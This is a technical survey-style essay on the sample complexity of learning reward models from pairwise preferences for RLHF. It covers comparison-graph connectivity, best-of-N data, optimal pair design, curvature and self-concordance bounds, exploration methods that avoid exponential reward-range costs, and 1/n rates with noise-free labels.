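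For separate items with Q uniform and rewards that sum to zero, the numerator is θᵀΣθ and the variance is θᵀθ/d. Their smallest ratio is dλ₂, so the connectivity degree is the number of items times the Laplacian eigenvalue λ₂. In the ten-item example, it is 2.22 when all pairs are compared and 0.109 for the chain. The mean squared error over target pairs is therefore at most 0.9 times the error on the compared pairs when all pairs are compared, and at most 18 times for the chain. The factor of 0.9 is below 1 because two uniform draws pick the same item one time in ten, and the error is then zero.

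For linear rewards, let Σ_Q be the covariance of the features under Q, with features centred within each prompt. The connectivity degree is then the smallest eigenvalue of

Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ Σ_Q^(−1/2).

Unlike the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, this number does not change when the features are rescaled, and a poorly covered direction lowers it only to the extent that target responses vary in that direction. Neither matrix involves labels, so an analyst can calculate the number before paying for any. Enlarging the function class can lower connectivity but cannot raise it, because the minimum is then taken over more functions. If a linear class has low connectivity, any neural network class that contains it therefore has connectivity at least as low.

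### Does connectivity predict accuracy?

Pukdee and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data with 16 items, where the true reward was the cosine similarity of two embeddings from a small neural network. They drew losing responses (negatives) with probability proportional to exp(α × reward) and varied α from −16 to 16. Negative values of α make easy negatives, those with low rewards, more likely, and positive values make hard negatives, those with high rewards, more likely. For each α, they adjusted the distribution of winning responses so that the true reward stayed the same.

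Connectivity was highest, at 3.97, for α = −0.5. It fell to 0.033 at α = −16 and 0.006 at α = 16, where nearly all comparisons involved the same few items. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. The paper attributes this asymmetry to the worst-case nature of the measure, since the true reward may not be among the functions that are hard to learn. That would explain good accuracy despite low connectivity, which is the opposite case. A better explanation follows from the paper's own accuracy bound. An estimate puts a pair in the wrong order only if its error is at least as large as the true reward difference. By Markov's inequality, for any threshold k,

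accuracy ≥ (share of target pairs whose true reward difference is at least k) − (mean squared error)/k².

Connectivity affects only the second term. If most target pairs are close calls, even a small error reverses many of them.

Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers multiplied the true reward by a constant to make reward differences larger or smaller, then chose the negative samples to maximise connectivity. Connectivity rose in every case, but accuracy improved only when the differences were large.

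They also trained four linear reward heads on frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each using 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, SHP comes from Reddit votes, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested all four heads on the same UltraFeedback pairs, relabelled by a strong reward model.

| Training data | Fitted reward difference | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
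|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest reward differences but did better than both safety datasets, which fits its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback had lower connectivity than SHP and still did best, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its larger reward differences. But two measures could explain many possible rankings of only four datasets, and the datasets differ in label quality and in how closely their labels match those of the test set. The connectivity values also look unreliable. This experiment's version of the measure equals 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback scored 0.0009 on its own test set. Estimation noise is a likely cause, because the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix with thousands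 of dimensions is hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs.

### Pairs from best-of-N sampling

Many developers build comparisons by drawing N responses to a prompt and taking the best as the winner and either the worst or a random other response as the loser. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* finds that N has two opposite effects on learning.

The first is that a larger N increases the reward differences in the fitted model. In the simplest version, the loser is an independent draw from the same base distribution. When each possible response is rare, the difference between two responses is then about

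(N − 1) × log(F/F′),

where F and F′ are the shares of the base distribution that score no higher than each of them. For responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles, this difference is 0.59 when N = 2 and 8.8 when N = 16. The fitted reward ranks responses in the same order as the underlying one but has a different scale, which depends on N.

A larger N also narrows the set of comparisons. With a random loser, the comparison graph approaches a star centred on the best response. With the worst response as the loser, it approaches a single link between best and worst, and the responses in between have almost no comparisons. The paper describes the loss of connectivity as exponential in N. This seems too pessimistic for random losers, because the exponential expression is a lower bound and the matching upper bound has a term that does not shrink with N. If ten responses are equally likely, the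 star in the table above has half the λ₂ of all pairs. With best-against-worst pairs, however, λ₂ does go to zero.

The paper recommends a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N when labels are plentiful and generating responses is the main cost. In its synthetic experiment, N = 2 matched or beat larger values with 8,192 or more comparisons, and led N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points at 131,072. On UltraFeedback prompts, small N never overtook large N. There, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, although the N = 16 pairs required twice as many generated responses.

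Whether this saves labels depends on how they are counted. The paper says that a knockout tournament finds the best of N responses with about log₂ N comparisons, but log₂ N is the number of rounds, and the tournament takes N − 1 comparisons. An annotator who judges two responses at a time would need 30,720 judgements for the 2,048 pairs with N = 16, but only 8,192 for the 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The advice to use a large N therefore holds only if picking the best of many responses takes little more effort than judging two, as it may with images.

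The fitted difference between two responses grows faster with N when more of the base distribution lies between them. Developers should therefore generate many responses that fall between the ones the reward model must tell apart, such as mediocre answers between harmful and acceptable ones when training for safety. With N = 4 and 512 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy, but adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

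### Choosing pairs by optimal design

A developer who can generate responses easily can also choose which pairs to label. The goal is to minimize the largest value of vᵀΣ⁻¹v, from the first inequality of this discussion, over all pairs in the pool. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, do this for linear rewards before collecting any labels. They use the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, a classical result on experimental design, which states that if the candidate differences span d dimensions, some allocation of comparisons brings this largest value down to d, and none can bring it lower. For ten separate items, d is 9. Comparing all pairs equally gives 9 for every pair, so it is optimal, while the chain gives 81 for its two ends.

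For a large pool, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm finds a near-optimal allocation. It starts with equal weights and repeatedly shifts weight towards the pair with the largest vᵀΣ⁻¹v. Zhu and colleagues suggest nearly the same rule for choosing the next comparison when labels arrive one at a time. With an optimal allocation, e is of order √(d/n) and the factor √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) is at most √d, so the error on every pair in the pool is of order d/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Scheid and colleagues use this to bound the largest regret over prompts, and prove a lower bound that matches up to constants and logarithms. They also point out that comparing two good responses with similar features gives little information.

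This design treats every label as equally informative, whatever the reward difference. Their assumptions keep reward differences below 2, where the curvature varies by a factor of at most 2.4, so the design loses little efficiency. With a wider range, the best pairs depend on the rewards. Suppose three items have rewards 0, s and 2s, and we want to estimate the difference between the first and the last. Comparing those two directly is most efficient when their rewards are close. Once their rewards differ by more than about 3.3, so that the better one wins over 96.5% of the time, splitting the comparisons between the two neighbouring pairs is more efficient. Liu and colleagues note that optimal-design methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model because the developer does not know the rewards in advance.

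Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs to improve the final language model rather than the accuracy of the reward. They generate many responses per prompt, label only selected pairs, and train with direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Their matching upper and lower bounds on the gap to the best policy depend on the chosen pairs through a single information matrix. That matrix gives most weight to the parameter directions that affect the final policy, so the best allocation can differ from one that aims for equal accuracy on all pairs. In tests on synthetic data, IMDb reviews and Anthropic's HH dataset, their designs needed fewer labels than common selection rules to reach the same performance.

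## How much do large reward differences cost?

The standard bound on the MLE's error contains a factor of 1/γ, which grows exponentially with the reward range. This factor appears because the proof treats every comparison as if it were as one-sided as the most one-sided pair allowed. Most datasets also contain pairs with closer rewards, which provide most of the information about the rewards.

### Average curvature instead of the minimum

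The Fisher information describes how precisely labels determine the parameter in large samples. For the logistic link it is

H = the average of σ′(θ₀·z) zzᵀ over the compared pairs,

where σ′(u), the derivative of the logistic function, is the curvature at reward difference u. As n grows, the distribution of the MLE approaches a normal distribution with mean θ₀ and covariance H⁻¹/n. The proof of the standard bound replaces every factor σ′(θ₀·z) with γ, which turns H into γΣ. H is always at least as large as γΣ, and it can be much larger.

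The gap is easy to calculate when the feature differences z are normally distributed with mean zero and identity covariance. The reward difference θ₀·z is then normal with standard deviation β, the length of θ₀. Doubling every reward doubles β. Several papers call β the inverse temperature or the signal strength.

The area under the curve σ′(u) is 1, and almost all of it lies between −5 and 5. When β is large, the density of the reward differences is nearly constant over that interval, at 1/(β√(2π)), so the average curvature is close to that value, or about 0.04 when β = 10. The curvature at a reward difference of 10 is 0.000045, nearly 900 times smaller. A normal distribution has no largest value, so γ is zero and the standard bound gives no guarantee. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (Hsu and Mazumdar, 2024) proves matching upper and lower bounds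 of order 1/β for the average curvature when β is above 1.

At β = 10, 16% of the comparisons have a reward difference between −2 and 2, but they supply about three-quarters of the average curvature. In most of the others, the better option is almost certain to win, so the label adds little information. Overall, 1,000 labels at β = 10 provide as much curvature as about 157 labels on evenly matched pairs. The number of labels needed for a given amount of curvature grows in proportion to β, not exponentially.

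### Ordering gets easier and magnitude gets harder

The average curvature describes most directions in parameter space, but not the direction of θ₀. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) show in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* that when feature differences are normally distributed, H has one value along θ₀ and another in every direction perpendicular to it.

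For a unit vector v perpendicular to θ₀, v·z is independent of the reward difference, so the information vᵀHv is the average curvature, about 0.40/β. Along θ₀, a comparison is informative only if its reward difference is at most a few units, so the component of z in that direction is at most a few multiples of 1/β. The information contains the square of this component, which adds a factor of order 1/β², and the information along θ₀ is about 1.31/β³.

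These two values control different properties of the reward. The direction of θ₀ determines how the reward orders any two responses, because multiplying θ₀ by a positive number never changes the sign of θ₀·z. The length of θ₀ determines how large the reward differences are. An error at right angles to θ₀ turns the fitted direction by roughly that error divided by β. For large β and n, the typical errors are therefore

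direction error ≈ √((d − 1)/(0.40 βn)),

length error ≈ √(β³/(1.31 n)).

The direction error falls as rewards get larger, and the length error rises. The table gives both for ten features and 10,000 comparisons, using the exact averages instead of the large-β approximations. If the angle between the fitted and true parameter vectors is a radians, the fit ranks a fraction a/π of new pairs from the same distribution in the wrong order.

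| β | Information across θ₀ | Information along θ₀ | Direction error | Pairs in the wrong order | Length error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.066 | 2.1% | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.9% | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.0012 | 0.015 | 0.5% | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.013 | 0.000048 | 0.0087 | 0.3% | 1.4 |

When β rises from 1 to 30, the share of reversed pairs falls by a factof about 7, while the length error grows by a factor of about 55. The error rises only from 2.6% to 4.8% of the length.

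The split arises because upsets, in which the worse option wins, become rarer as β grows. They make up about 5.5% of labels at β = 10 and 1.8% at β = 30. Fewer upsets make it easier to locate the boundary between pairs that the reward should order one way and those it should order the other way. But the length affects the labels only through how often upsets occur, so it becomes harder to estimate.

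Excess log loss does not depend on β in large samples. Its average is d/(2n), which is 0.0005 in every row of the table. Large reward differences therefore reduce ordering errors, leave excess log loss unchanged and increase the error in the size of the rewards.

### Self-concordance

These calculations use the curvature at θ₀, but the error proof depends on the curvature all along the line from θ₀ to the MLE. The standard proof uses the minimum curvature over the whole allowed range. Self-concordance avoids this by limiting how quickly the curvature can change.

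For the logistic link, the derivative of σ′ is σ′(1 − 2σ), which lies between −σ′ and σ′. The logarithm of the curvature therefore changes by at most 1 for each unit of reward difference, so

σ′(u + t) ≥ exp(−|t|) σ′(u).

If the estimate of a reward difference is off by 0.1, the curvature at the estimate is at most 10% lower than at the true difference. If it is off by 1, the curvature is at most 63% lower. The inequality holds for every u, so these limits are the same at a reward difference of 10 as at 0.

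Yurii Nesterov and Arkadi Nemirovski introduced self-concordance in 1994 to analyse optimisation algorithms. Their version bounds the third derivative by the second derivative to the power 3/2, a condition the logistic loss does not satisfy. Francis Bach removed the exponent in 2010 to cover logistic regression. Ostrovskii and Bach (2018), in *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance*, use both versions to find how large a sample must be before large-sample theory applies.

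A simplified version of the argument measures the error by

e_H = √(Δᵀ H Δ),

which weights each squared error in a reward difference by the curvature of that pair. It has four steps.

1. Take all parameters with e_H ≤ r, where r is small enough that none of them changes a compared reward difference by more than 1. By the inequality above, the second derivative of the loss is at least 0.37H everywhere in this region.
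2. On the edge of the region, the loss exceeds ℓ(θ₀) by at least 0.18r² − s_H r, where s_H = √(gᵀH⁻¹g) measures the gradient at θ₀. This is positive if s_H is below 0.18r.
3. The loss is convex. If it is higher everywhere on the edge than at θ₀, the MLE must lie inside.
4. Inside the region, the same inequality gives e_H ≤ 5.4 s_H.

When the model is realizable, the gradient has covariance H/n, so the expected value of s_H² is exactly d/n. The error e_H is therefore of order √(d/n), with no factor of 1/γ.

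Large rewards now increase the sample size that the first two steps require. The reward difference of a pair changes by at most r√(zᵀH⁻¹z), so n must be at least of order d times the largest value of zᵀH⁻¹z. Ostrovskii and Bach prove that a sample of order ρd² is enough for a realizable logistic model, under conditions on the tails of the features. Here ρ measures how weak the curvature is at the truth, and can be taken to be the largest ratio of vᵀΣv to vᵀHv over all directions v. It is about 810 for normal feature differences with β = 10, but it can be as large as 1/γ for other data, so the minimum sample size may again contain the exponential factor. Ostrovskii and Bach also reduce d² to nearly d under a stronger assumption about the features near θ₀.

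Chardon and colleagues compare three analyses of the same estimator when feature differences are normally distributed. The table omits constants, logarithms and the confidence level, and applies when β is at least about 3.

| Analysis | Comparisons required | Bound on excess log loss |
|---|---|---|
| General result for light-tailed features | exp(cβ)d | exp(cβ)d/n |
| Ostrovskii and Bach, applied to normal features | β⁸d | β³d/n |
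| Chardon and colleagues | βd | d/n |

If all constants are one, then with β = 10 and d = 10 the second row requires a billion comparisons and the third requires 100. The improvement comes entirely from better proofs, since the estimator and the data are the same. Little further improvement is possible, because the third row's error bound matches large-sample theory up to a constant, and a finite MLE often does not exist with fewer than order βd comparisons.

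### Three regimes for learning the direction

Hsu and Mazumdar study how many comparisons are needed to estimate the direction of θ₀ to within ε, again for normal feature differences. Up to logarithmic factors, the formula for this number changes when β is of order 1 and again when β is of order 1/ε. The examples set all constants to one.

| Reward scale | Comparisons needed | Example with d = 10 and ε = 0.01 |
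|---|---|---|
| β below 1 | d/(β²ε²) | β = 0.1: 10 million |
| β between 1 and 1/ε | d/(βε²) | β = 10: 10,000 |
| β above 1/ε | d/ε | β = 1,000: 1,000 |

The Fisher information explains the first two rows. When β is small, nearly every pair has curvature close to 1/4, so the parameter error is of order √(d/n) whatever the value of β. The direction error is the parameter error divided by β, so doubling the rewards cuts the required sample by a factor of four. Once β passes 1, the average curvature starts to fall like 1/β. The required sample then shrinks like 1/β instead of 1/β², so doubling the rewards only halves it.

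When β is above 1/ε, the local approximation no longer applies. Turning θ₀ by ε then changes a typical reward difference by βε, which is more than 1, so self-concordance no longer keeps the curvature close to its value at the truth. Label noise mainly affects pairs with a reward difference of order 1, which make up about 1/β of all pairs. The two candidate directions give opposite rankings for a fraction of about ε of the pairs. Because ε is larger than 1/β, most of these pairs have almost no label noise, and d/ε comparisons include about d of them. Larger rewards don't further reduce the number of comparisons needed, because the labels on these pairs are already nearly noise-free.

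The lower bound in the first two regimes uses the same idea as the two-point argument for a single pair, with average curvature in place of the maximum of 1/4. For two unit directions a distance ε apart, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence per label is exactly

β²ε²/2 × (average curvature).

For large β this is about 0.2βε², so distinguishing the candidates in d dimensions takes on the order of d/(βε²) labels. In the third regime, Hsu and Mazumdar instead count the labellings of the data that a linear rule can produce.

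Hsu and Mazumdar's upper bounds use a different estimator in each regime. For small β, the estimator signs each feature difference by its label, averages the results, and scales the average to length 1. For larger β, they minimise either a piecewise linear loss or the number of misordered training pairs, over all parameters of length 1. Neither problem is convex, and they left open whether the ordinary MLE does as well. Chardon and colleagues showed that it does in the middle regime. With at least order βd comparisons, the MLE's direction error is of order √(d/(βn)), without extra logarithms. At n = βd this error equals 1/β, which is the boundary between the second and third regimes.

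### The scale of the rewards

Hsu and Mazumdar estimate the direction without knowing or estimating β. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer (2023), in *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples*, estimate both. They assume that an annotator's label is the sign of the true reward difference plus normal noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio corresponds to β. They fit a logistic model and limit the parameter's length to a very large value. The logistic link is slightly wrong for normal noise, but the best-fitting parameter still has the correct direction, and its length increases with the signal-to-noise ratio.

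With at least order βd log n comparisons, they bound the two errors by

direction: √(d log n/(βn)),

length: √(β³d log n/n).

Halving the noise doubles β, which lowers the direction bound by a factor of 1.4 and raises the length bound by a factor of 2.8. Both bounds scale with the same powers of β as in the Fisher information.

With fewer comparisons, the direction error is at most of order (d log n)/n, the same rate as with noiseless labels. But the fitted length is at least of order n/(d log n), no matter how small the true length is within this regime, so it depends more on the sample size than on the rewards. A developer who reads the fitted reward scale as a measure of how strongly annotators feel would be misled, even if the ordering is very accurate.

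The Fisher information suggests that the factor d in the length bound is unnecessary, since the length is only one number. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, confirm this for logistic labels. The smallest worst-case length error is of order √(β³/n), even if the true direction is known. Their lower bound compares two lengths that differ by a small multiple of this amount. When feature differences are normally distributed, n labels are not enough to tell the two lengths apart reliably.

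They also improve the bound for the MLE to

√(β³/n) + β²d/n,

up to logarithms. The second term appears to be a bias, because the MLE tends to overestimate the length. When d is a small fraction of n, high-dimensional theory puts this bias at about d/(2βc₀n), where c₀ is the information along θ₀. With β = 10, 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, the bias is about 0.4 and the standard error is only 0.09. The fitted rewards would be about 4% too spread out, and the usual confidence interval would miss the true scale. The paper's simulations agree with the formula, but a proof that the bias must be this large in finite samples is still missing.

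Chen and Mazumdar remove the bias with an estimator that splits the data. One part of the data gives a direction, and another gives the best length along that direction. Because the direction is slightly wrong, this length comes out too small, so a further step corrects for it. The final length error is of order √(β³/n). The best possible error for the whole parameter is of order

√(βd/n) + √(β³/n).

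The direction contributes most of the error when d is above β². With 4,096 features and β = 10, it contributes over six times as much as the length. A reward model with many features can therefore have a larger total error in its ordering of responses than in its scale, even though the comparisons give much less information about scale.

### When the exponential cost is real

The results for normal features assume a realizable model, independent comparisons and a specific distribution of feature differences. That distribution matters because it always contains pairs with similar rewards. At scale β, a fraction of about 0.8/β of the pairs have a reward difference between −1 and 1. The feature differences of these pairs also vary freely in every direction orthogonal to θ₀, so the pairs provide information about all those directions. A dataset of language model responses may lack one or both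 of these properties.

Chardon and colleagues give an example in which each feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the reward difference depends on only one feature, with weight B. Every reward difference is then B or −B, so no pair has nearly equal rewards. With at most 0.1 exp(B) comparisons, the probability that a finite MLE exists is at most 10%. For B = 10, this applies to samples of up to 2,200 comparisons, whatever the number of features. If the same total weight is spread evenly over all d features, the MLE behaves almost as it does for normal features until B reaches order √d. The features are bounded in both cases, so extreme feature values don't explain the exponential growth in the number of comparisons needed.

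They replace the normal distribution with three conditions. Feature differences must have light tails, and close pairs must not be too common. There must also be enough close pairs, and these must differ sufficiently in every other direction. They show that this third condition is nearly necessary. If the conditions hold at the scale of the true rewards, the results for normal features carry over with extra factors of log β.

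The same problem can arise with a few ordinary comparisons. Suppose that responses A, B and C have rewards 9, 8 and 0, and annotators compare A with C and B with C equally often. A wins 99.988% of its comparisons and B wins 99.966%. Estimating the reward difference between A and B with a standard error of 0.5 then takes about 89,000 labels, compared with about 20 if annotators compare A directly with B. The comparison graph is connected, but both of its links have very low curvature. For a dataset like this, the number of labels needed does grow exponentially with the reward range.

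Best-of-N sampling can produce data of this kind when N is large, since it tends to pair very good responses with much worse ones. After a first round of labels, a developer can check for the problem by replacing θ₀ with its estimate in the formula for H and calculating the eigenvalues of H. If H has small eigenvalues in directions where Σ has large ones, there are enough comparisons in those directions, but their outcomes are too predictable. The check is only approximate, because an overestimated reward scale makes the curvature look lower than it is.

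Predictions can also be worse if the data are chosen adversarially. *Logistic Regression* (Hazan, Koren and Levy, 2014) considers features of length at most 1 and parameters of length at most D. In two or more dimensions, every learning algorithm has an expected excess log loss of at least order √(D/n) on some distribution, as long as n is at most of order exp(D). A rate of 1/n with only a polynomial dependence on D is therefore impossible in that range. In one dimension, the lower bound is of order (D/n)^(2/3). These results are consistent with those for normal features, because the construction chooses the feature distribution and, as Hsu and Mazumdar point out, uses labels that no logistic model generates.

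### Avoiding one-sided pairs during training

In online RLHF, annotators label new responses while the language model is training, so the developer can stop collecting one-sided pairs. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this to obtain a guarantee that is polynomial in R_max, their bound on the difference between any two rewards. Earlier guarantees for online RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model were all exponential in the reward range.

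They trace the exponential factor to the step from preference probabilities to rewards. A small error in the probability that y beats y′ corresponds to a reward error of about

(probability error)/σ′(reward difference between y and y′).

A probability error of 0.0001 corresponds to a reward error of about 0.8 when the reward difference is 9, but only 0.0005 when the difference is 1. Many online methods compare a response from the current model with one from the original reference model. As training improves the current model, it wins nearly every comparison, and the labels no longer show which of its responses are best.

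The SE-POPO algorithm divides training into about R_max stages. In each stage, one response comes from the model being trained and the other from a fixed opponent. To encourage exploration, the model receives a bonus for responses with a high predicted probability of beating the opponent. At the end of the stage, the trained model becomes the next opponent. Even against a weak opponent, a stage can improve the reward by a constant amount, so after about R_max stages the opponent is good enough to make the comparisons close.

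The last stage relies on a lemma. If a response is at most 1 reward unit better than the opponent's response, its shortfall in reward from the best response is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win probability against the opponent. Close comparisons therefore convert probabilities to rewards at a polynomial cost. With high probability, the final policy is within ε of the best one after a number of samples of order

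dR_max⁷/ε²,

up to logarithms and a term for the size of the reward class.

This guarantee bounds the difference in average true reward between the best policy and the learned policy, but not the reward error. Because opponents improve over time, the algorithm gathers little precise information about how bad the worst responses are, and the guarantee does not require it. The lower bounds for estimating the length of θ₀ therefore still hold.

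The main theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features. Rewards that are linear in features do not generally produce such probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model, though an appendix extends the results to more general classes. With constants set to one, R_max⁷ is greater than exp(R_max) when R_max is between about 1.2 and 21, so the improvement matters mainly for very large ranges or if later work lowers the power.

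The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a reward model in place of human annotators, and three rounds of training. On new prompts from the training distribution, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO, an earlier exploration method, and 72.4% for iterative direct preference optimisation. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark, their length-controlled win rates were 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1%, respectively. This ranking is consistent with the theory, but the differences are small, and the experiments did not vary the reward range.

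Chen and colleagues ran iterative direct preference optimisation twice, once with both responses in each pair from the current model and once with one of them from the original model. After three rounds, the first version beat the original model 91.2% of the time and the second 89.4%. Their average rewards were about −0.02 and −2.63, respectively. (The printed results appear to swap these averages, since the paper's discussion and main results both give the higher one to training on the current model's own responses.) The difference of 2.6 reward units changed the win rate by less than two percentage points because both models already beat the original so often.

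## When can the parameter error shrink as fast as 1/n?

Without label noise, the 1/√n lower bound no longer applies, and in some settings the unsquared parameter error falls as 1/n. Jourdan and colleagues prove this for a problem that differs from ordinary reward learning. The data are n pairs (x, y) of independent draws from an unknown distribution with parameter θ₀, and a label for each pair that also depends on θ₀. In their main example, the reward of a draw is its log-probability under the true distribution, so the preferred draw is the one with the higher density. Even without the labels, the 2n draws give an error of order 1/√n.

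### Noisy labels improve only the constant

Take a normal distribution with unknown mean θ₀ and variance 1. The reward of x is −(x − θ₀)²/2 plus a constant, so the reward difference between x and y is

(x − y)(θ₀ − m), where m = (x + y)/2 is their midpoint.

Suppose first that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with this reward difference. Each pair of draws has Fisher information 2 about the mean. The label adds the average of σ′(reward difference) × (x − y)², because x − y is the rate at which the reward difference changes with the mean. This average is about 0.35, so the standard error of the MLE falls by 8%, from 1/√(2n) to 1/√(2.35n), but the rate stays at 1/√n. Jourdan and colleagues prove more generally that, under regularity conditions, adding noisy preferences never increases the asymptotic variance, but that the estimator still converges at the standard parametric rate.

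Noise-free labels don't change the rate either if the analyst keeps using the logistic loss. In the normal example, the standard error falls further, to about 0.54/√n. The loss models each label as a random choice, so a parameter that contradicts one label can still minimize the loss if it fits the others better. Without noise, a single contradicted label is enough to rule a parameter out.

### Each midpoint cuts the set of possible means

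With noise-free labels, the winner is always the draw closer to the mean. If the draws are 1.3 and 0.3, the mean must be above their midpoint, 0.8, if the first wins and below it if the second wins. After n pairs, the mean lies between the largest midpoint known to be below it and the smallest midpoint known to be above it. This interval is the feasible set, which contains every parameter that agrees with all the labels.

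The length of the interval depends on how close the midpoints come to the mean. The midpoints are normally distributed with mean θ₀ and variance 1/2, so their density at θ₀ is 1/√π, or about 0.56. A short stretch of length t on one side of the mean contains a given midpoint with probability of roughly 0.56t, so all n midpoints miss it with probability of roughly exp(−0.56nt). The gap on each side is therefore approximately exponential with mean √π/n, and the expected total length of the two gaps is about 3.5/n. (This ignores the chance of 2 in 2ⁿ that all the midpoints fall on the same side.) At n = 1,000, the feasible interval is about 0.0035 long, while the sample mean has a standard error of 0.022.

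The table compares root-mean-square errors in large samples.

| Estimator | Labels | Error, n = 1,000 | Error, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | None | 0.022 | 0.0022 |
| MLE | Noisy | 0.021 | 0.0021 |
| Logistic loss | Noise-free | 0.017 | 0.0017 |
| Centre of the feasible interval | Noise-free | 0.0013 | 0.000013 |

The sample mean would need about 320,000 pairs to match the accuracy that the centre of the interval reaches with 1,000.

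With noise-free labels, the likelihood is zero outside the feasible interval and proportional to the likelihood of the draws alone inside it. The constrained MLE is therefore the feasible value closest to the sample mean, not the centre of the interval. At n = 1,000, the sample mean falls outside the interval about 94% of the time, and the constrained MLE is then an endpoint. The constrained MLE's average absolute error is about 1.8/n, twice that of the centre, though both errors shrink as 1/n.

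### What the general theorem assumes

In higher dimensions, each label rules out all the means on one side of a hyperplane, and the feasible set is what remains. The proof follows a straight line from θ₀ in a direction v. Along this line, the reward difference of a pair starts at its true value u and changes at a rate s. If it moves towards zero, the pair's label flips after a distance |u/s|. The feasible set extends along v no further than the shortest of these distances. The shortest of n independent distances is of order 1/n if their density is positive at zero, for the same reason as with the midpoints.

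Jourdan and colleagues need four assumptions to extend this argument beyond the normal case. The theorem then holds for any estimator that picks a point in the feasible set.

The parameter is identifiable only if different values produce different labels for some pairs. This fails for the exponential distribution with unknown rate θ, whose log density is log θ − θx. The smaller draw has the higher density at every rate, so noise-free labels exclude no value of θ. Noisy labels would be more useful here, because θ determines how often the smaller draw loses. Identifiability also depends on the form of the feedback. Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, study labels that indicate whether the density of a single draw is above a known threshold. For the exponential distribution, these labels reveal the cutoff at which the density crosses the threshold.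 Two rates can share a cutoff, but the likelihood of the draws distinguishes them. The error then falls as 1/n, except at rates where the cutoff carries no local information about θ.

Each flip distance comes from a linear approximation to the reward difference, so the 1/n rate also requires the true feasible set to lie inside the set that these approximations define. This holds automatically for normal means, where the reward difference is exactly linear in θ. In other models, the reward difference could fall below zero along v and then rise above it again, which would make parameters far from θ₀ feasible even though the approximation excludes them.

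Preferences must be informative in every direction v, meaning that some pairs' labels would flip if the parameter moved along v. If the two draws in a pair never differ in some direction, the feasible set is unbounded in that direction, which is the coverage problem again. A poor parameterisation can cause a milder failure. For example, if the mean is written as θ³ and the true θ is zero, the reward difference has zero slope in θ at the true value. The interval for the mean still shrinks as 1/n, but the interval for θ shrinks only as n^(−1/3).

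The fourth assumption is that flip distances have a positive density at zero, so near-ties must occur. If annotators saw only pairs whose midpoints were at least 0.1 from the mean, the feasible interval would never be shorter than 0.2. For the cases in between, Jourdan and Flammarion's argument gives a rate of n^(−1/κ) if moving the parameter a distance t flips a label with probability of order t^κ. The normal example has κ = 1. If the density of the midpoints instead fell linearly to zero at the mean, κ would be 2, and noise-free labels would give only 1/√n.

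Normal distributions with known covariance, Laplace distributions with known scale and Rayleigh distributions all satisfy the four assumptions. The reward can be any increasing function of the density, not just the log-probability, because all such functions rank the draws in the same order and so give the same noise-free labels.

### Upper and lower bounds

For a d-dimensional normal distribution with identity covariance, the feasible set extends an average of about A_d/n from the truth in any fixed direction, where

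A_d = π Γ((d + 1)/2)/Γ(d/2)

and Γ is the gamma function. A_d is 1.8 in one dimension and 9.8 in 20, and it grows like 2.2√d. It grows because the difference between two random draws is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction when d is large, so each label cuts less deeply along v.

A guarantee for every feasible point must hold in all directions at once, including the one in which the feasible set is widest. Covering the directions takes a number of test directions exponential in d, and the bound grows with the logarithm of that number, so it increases by a factor of about d. Every feasible point is then within order d^(3/2)/n of the true parameter, up to logarithmic factors.

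Proving that no estimator can beat 1/n requires a different tool from the Kullback–Leibler divergence used for noisy labels. Midpoints that fall between two candidate means make both that divergence and the chi-squared divergence infinite, so a bound based on either is uninformative. The Cramér–Rao inequality, which bounds the variance of an unbiased estimator from below by the inverse Fisher information, doesn't apply either. It assumes that the likelihood varies smoothly with the parameter, but here the likelihood drops abruptly to zero at the edge of the feasible set.

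Jourdan and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance, which never exceeds 1. For densities p and q it is 1 − ∫√(pq). For two normal means a small distance t apart, it is approximately

0.56t + t²/4.

The first term, which is linear in t, is the probability that a midpoint falls between the two means. The second, which is quadratic, comes from the draws. With n pairs, an analyst can reliably tell the candidates apart only when n times the sum of these terms is at least of order 1. The quadratic term alone would require t to be of order 1/√n, but the linear term reduces this to 1/n.

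In one dimension, two means √π/n apart give identical labels on all n pairs with probability 1/e, or about 37%, and for large n the draws themselves barely help distinguish the means. Le Cam's two-point lemma then gives a lower bound of about 0.33/n on the worst-case expected absolute error of any estimator. The centre of the feasible interval achieves 0.89/n, which is within a factor of three of this bound, so little improvement is possible in one dimension.

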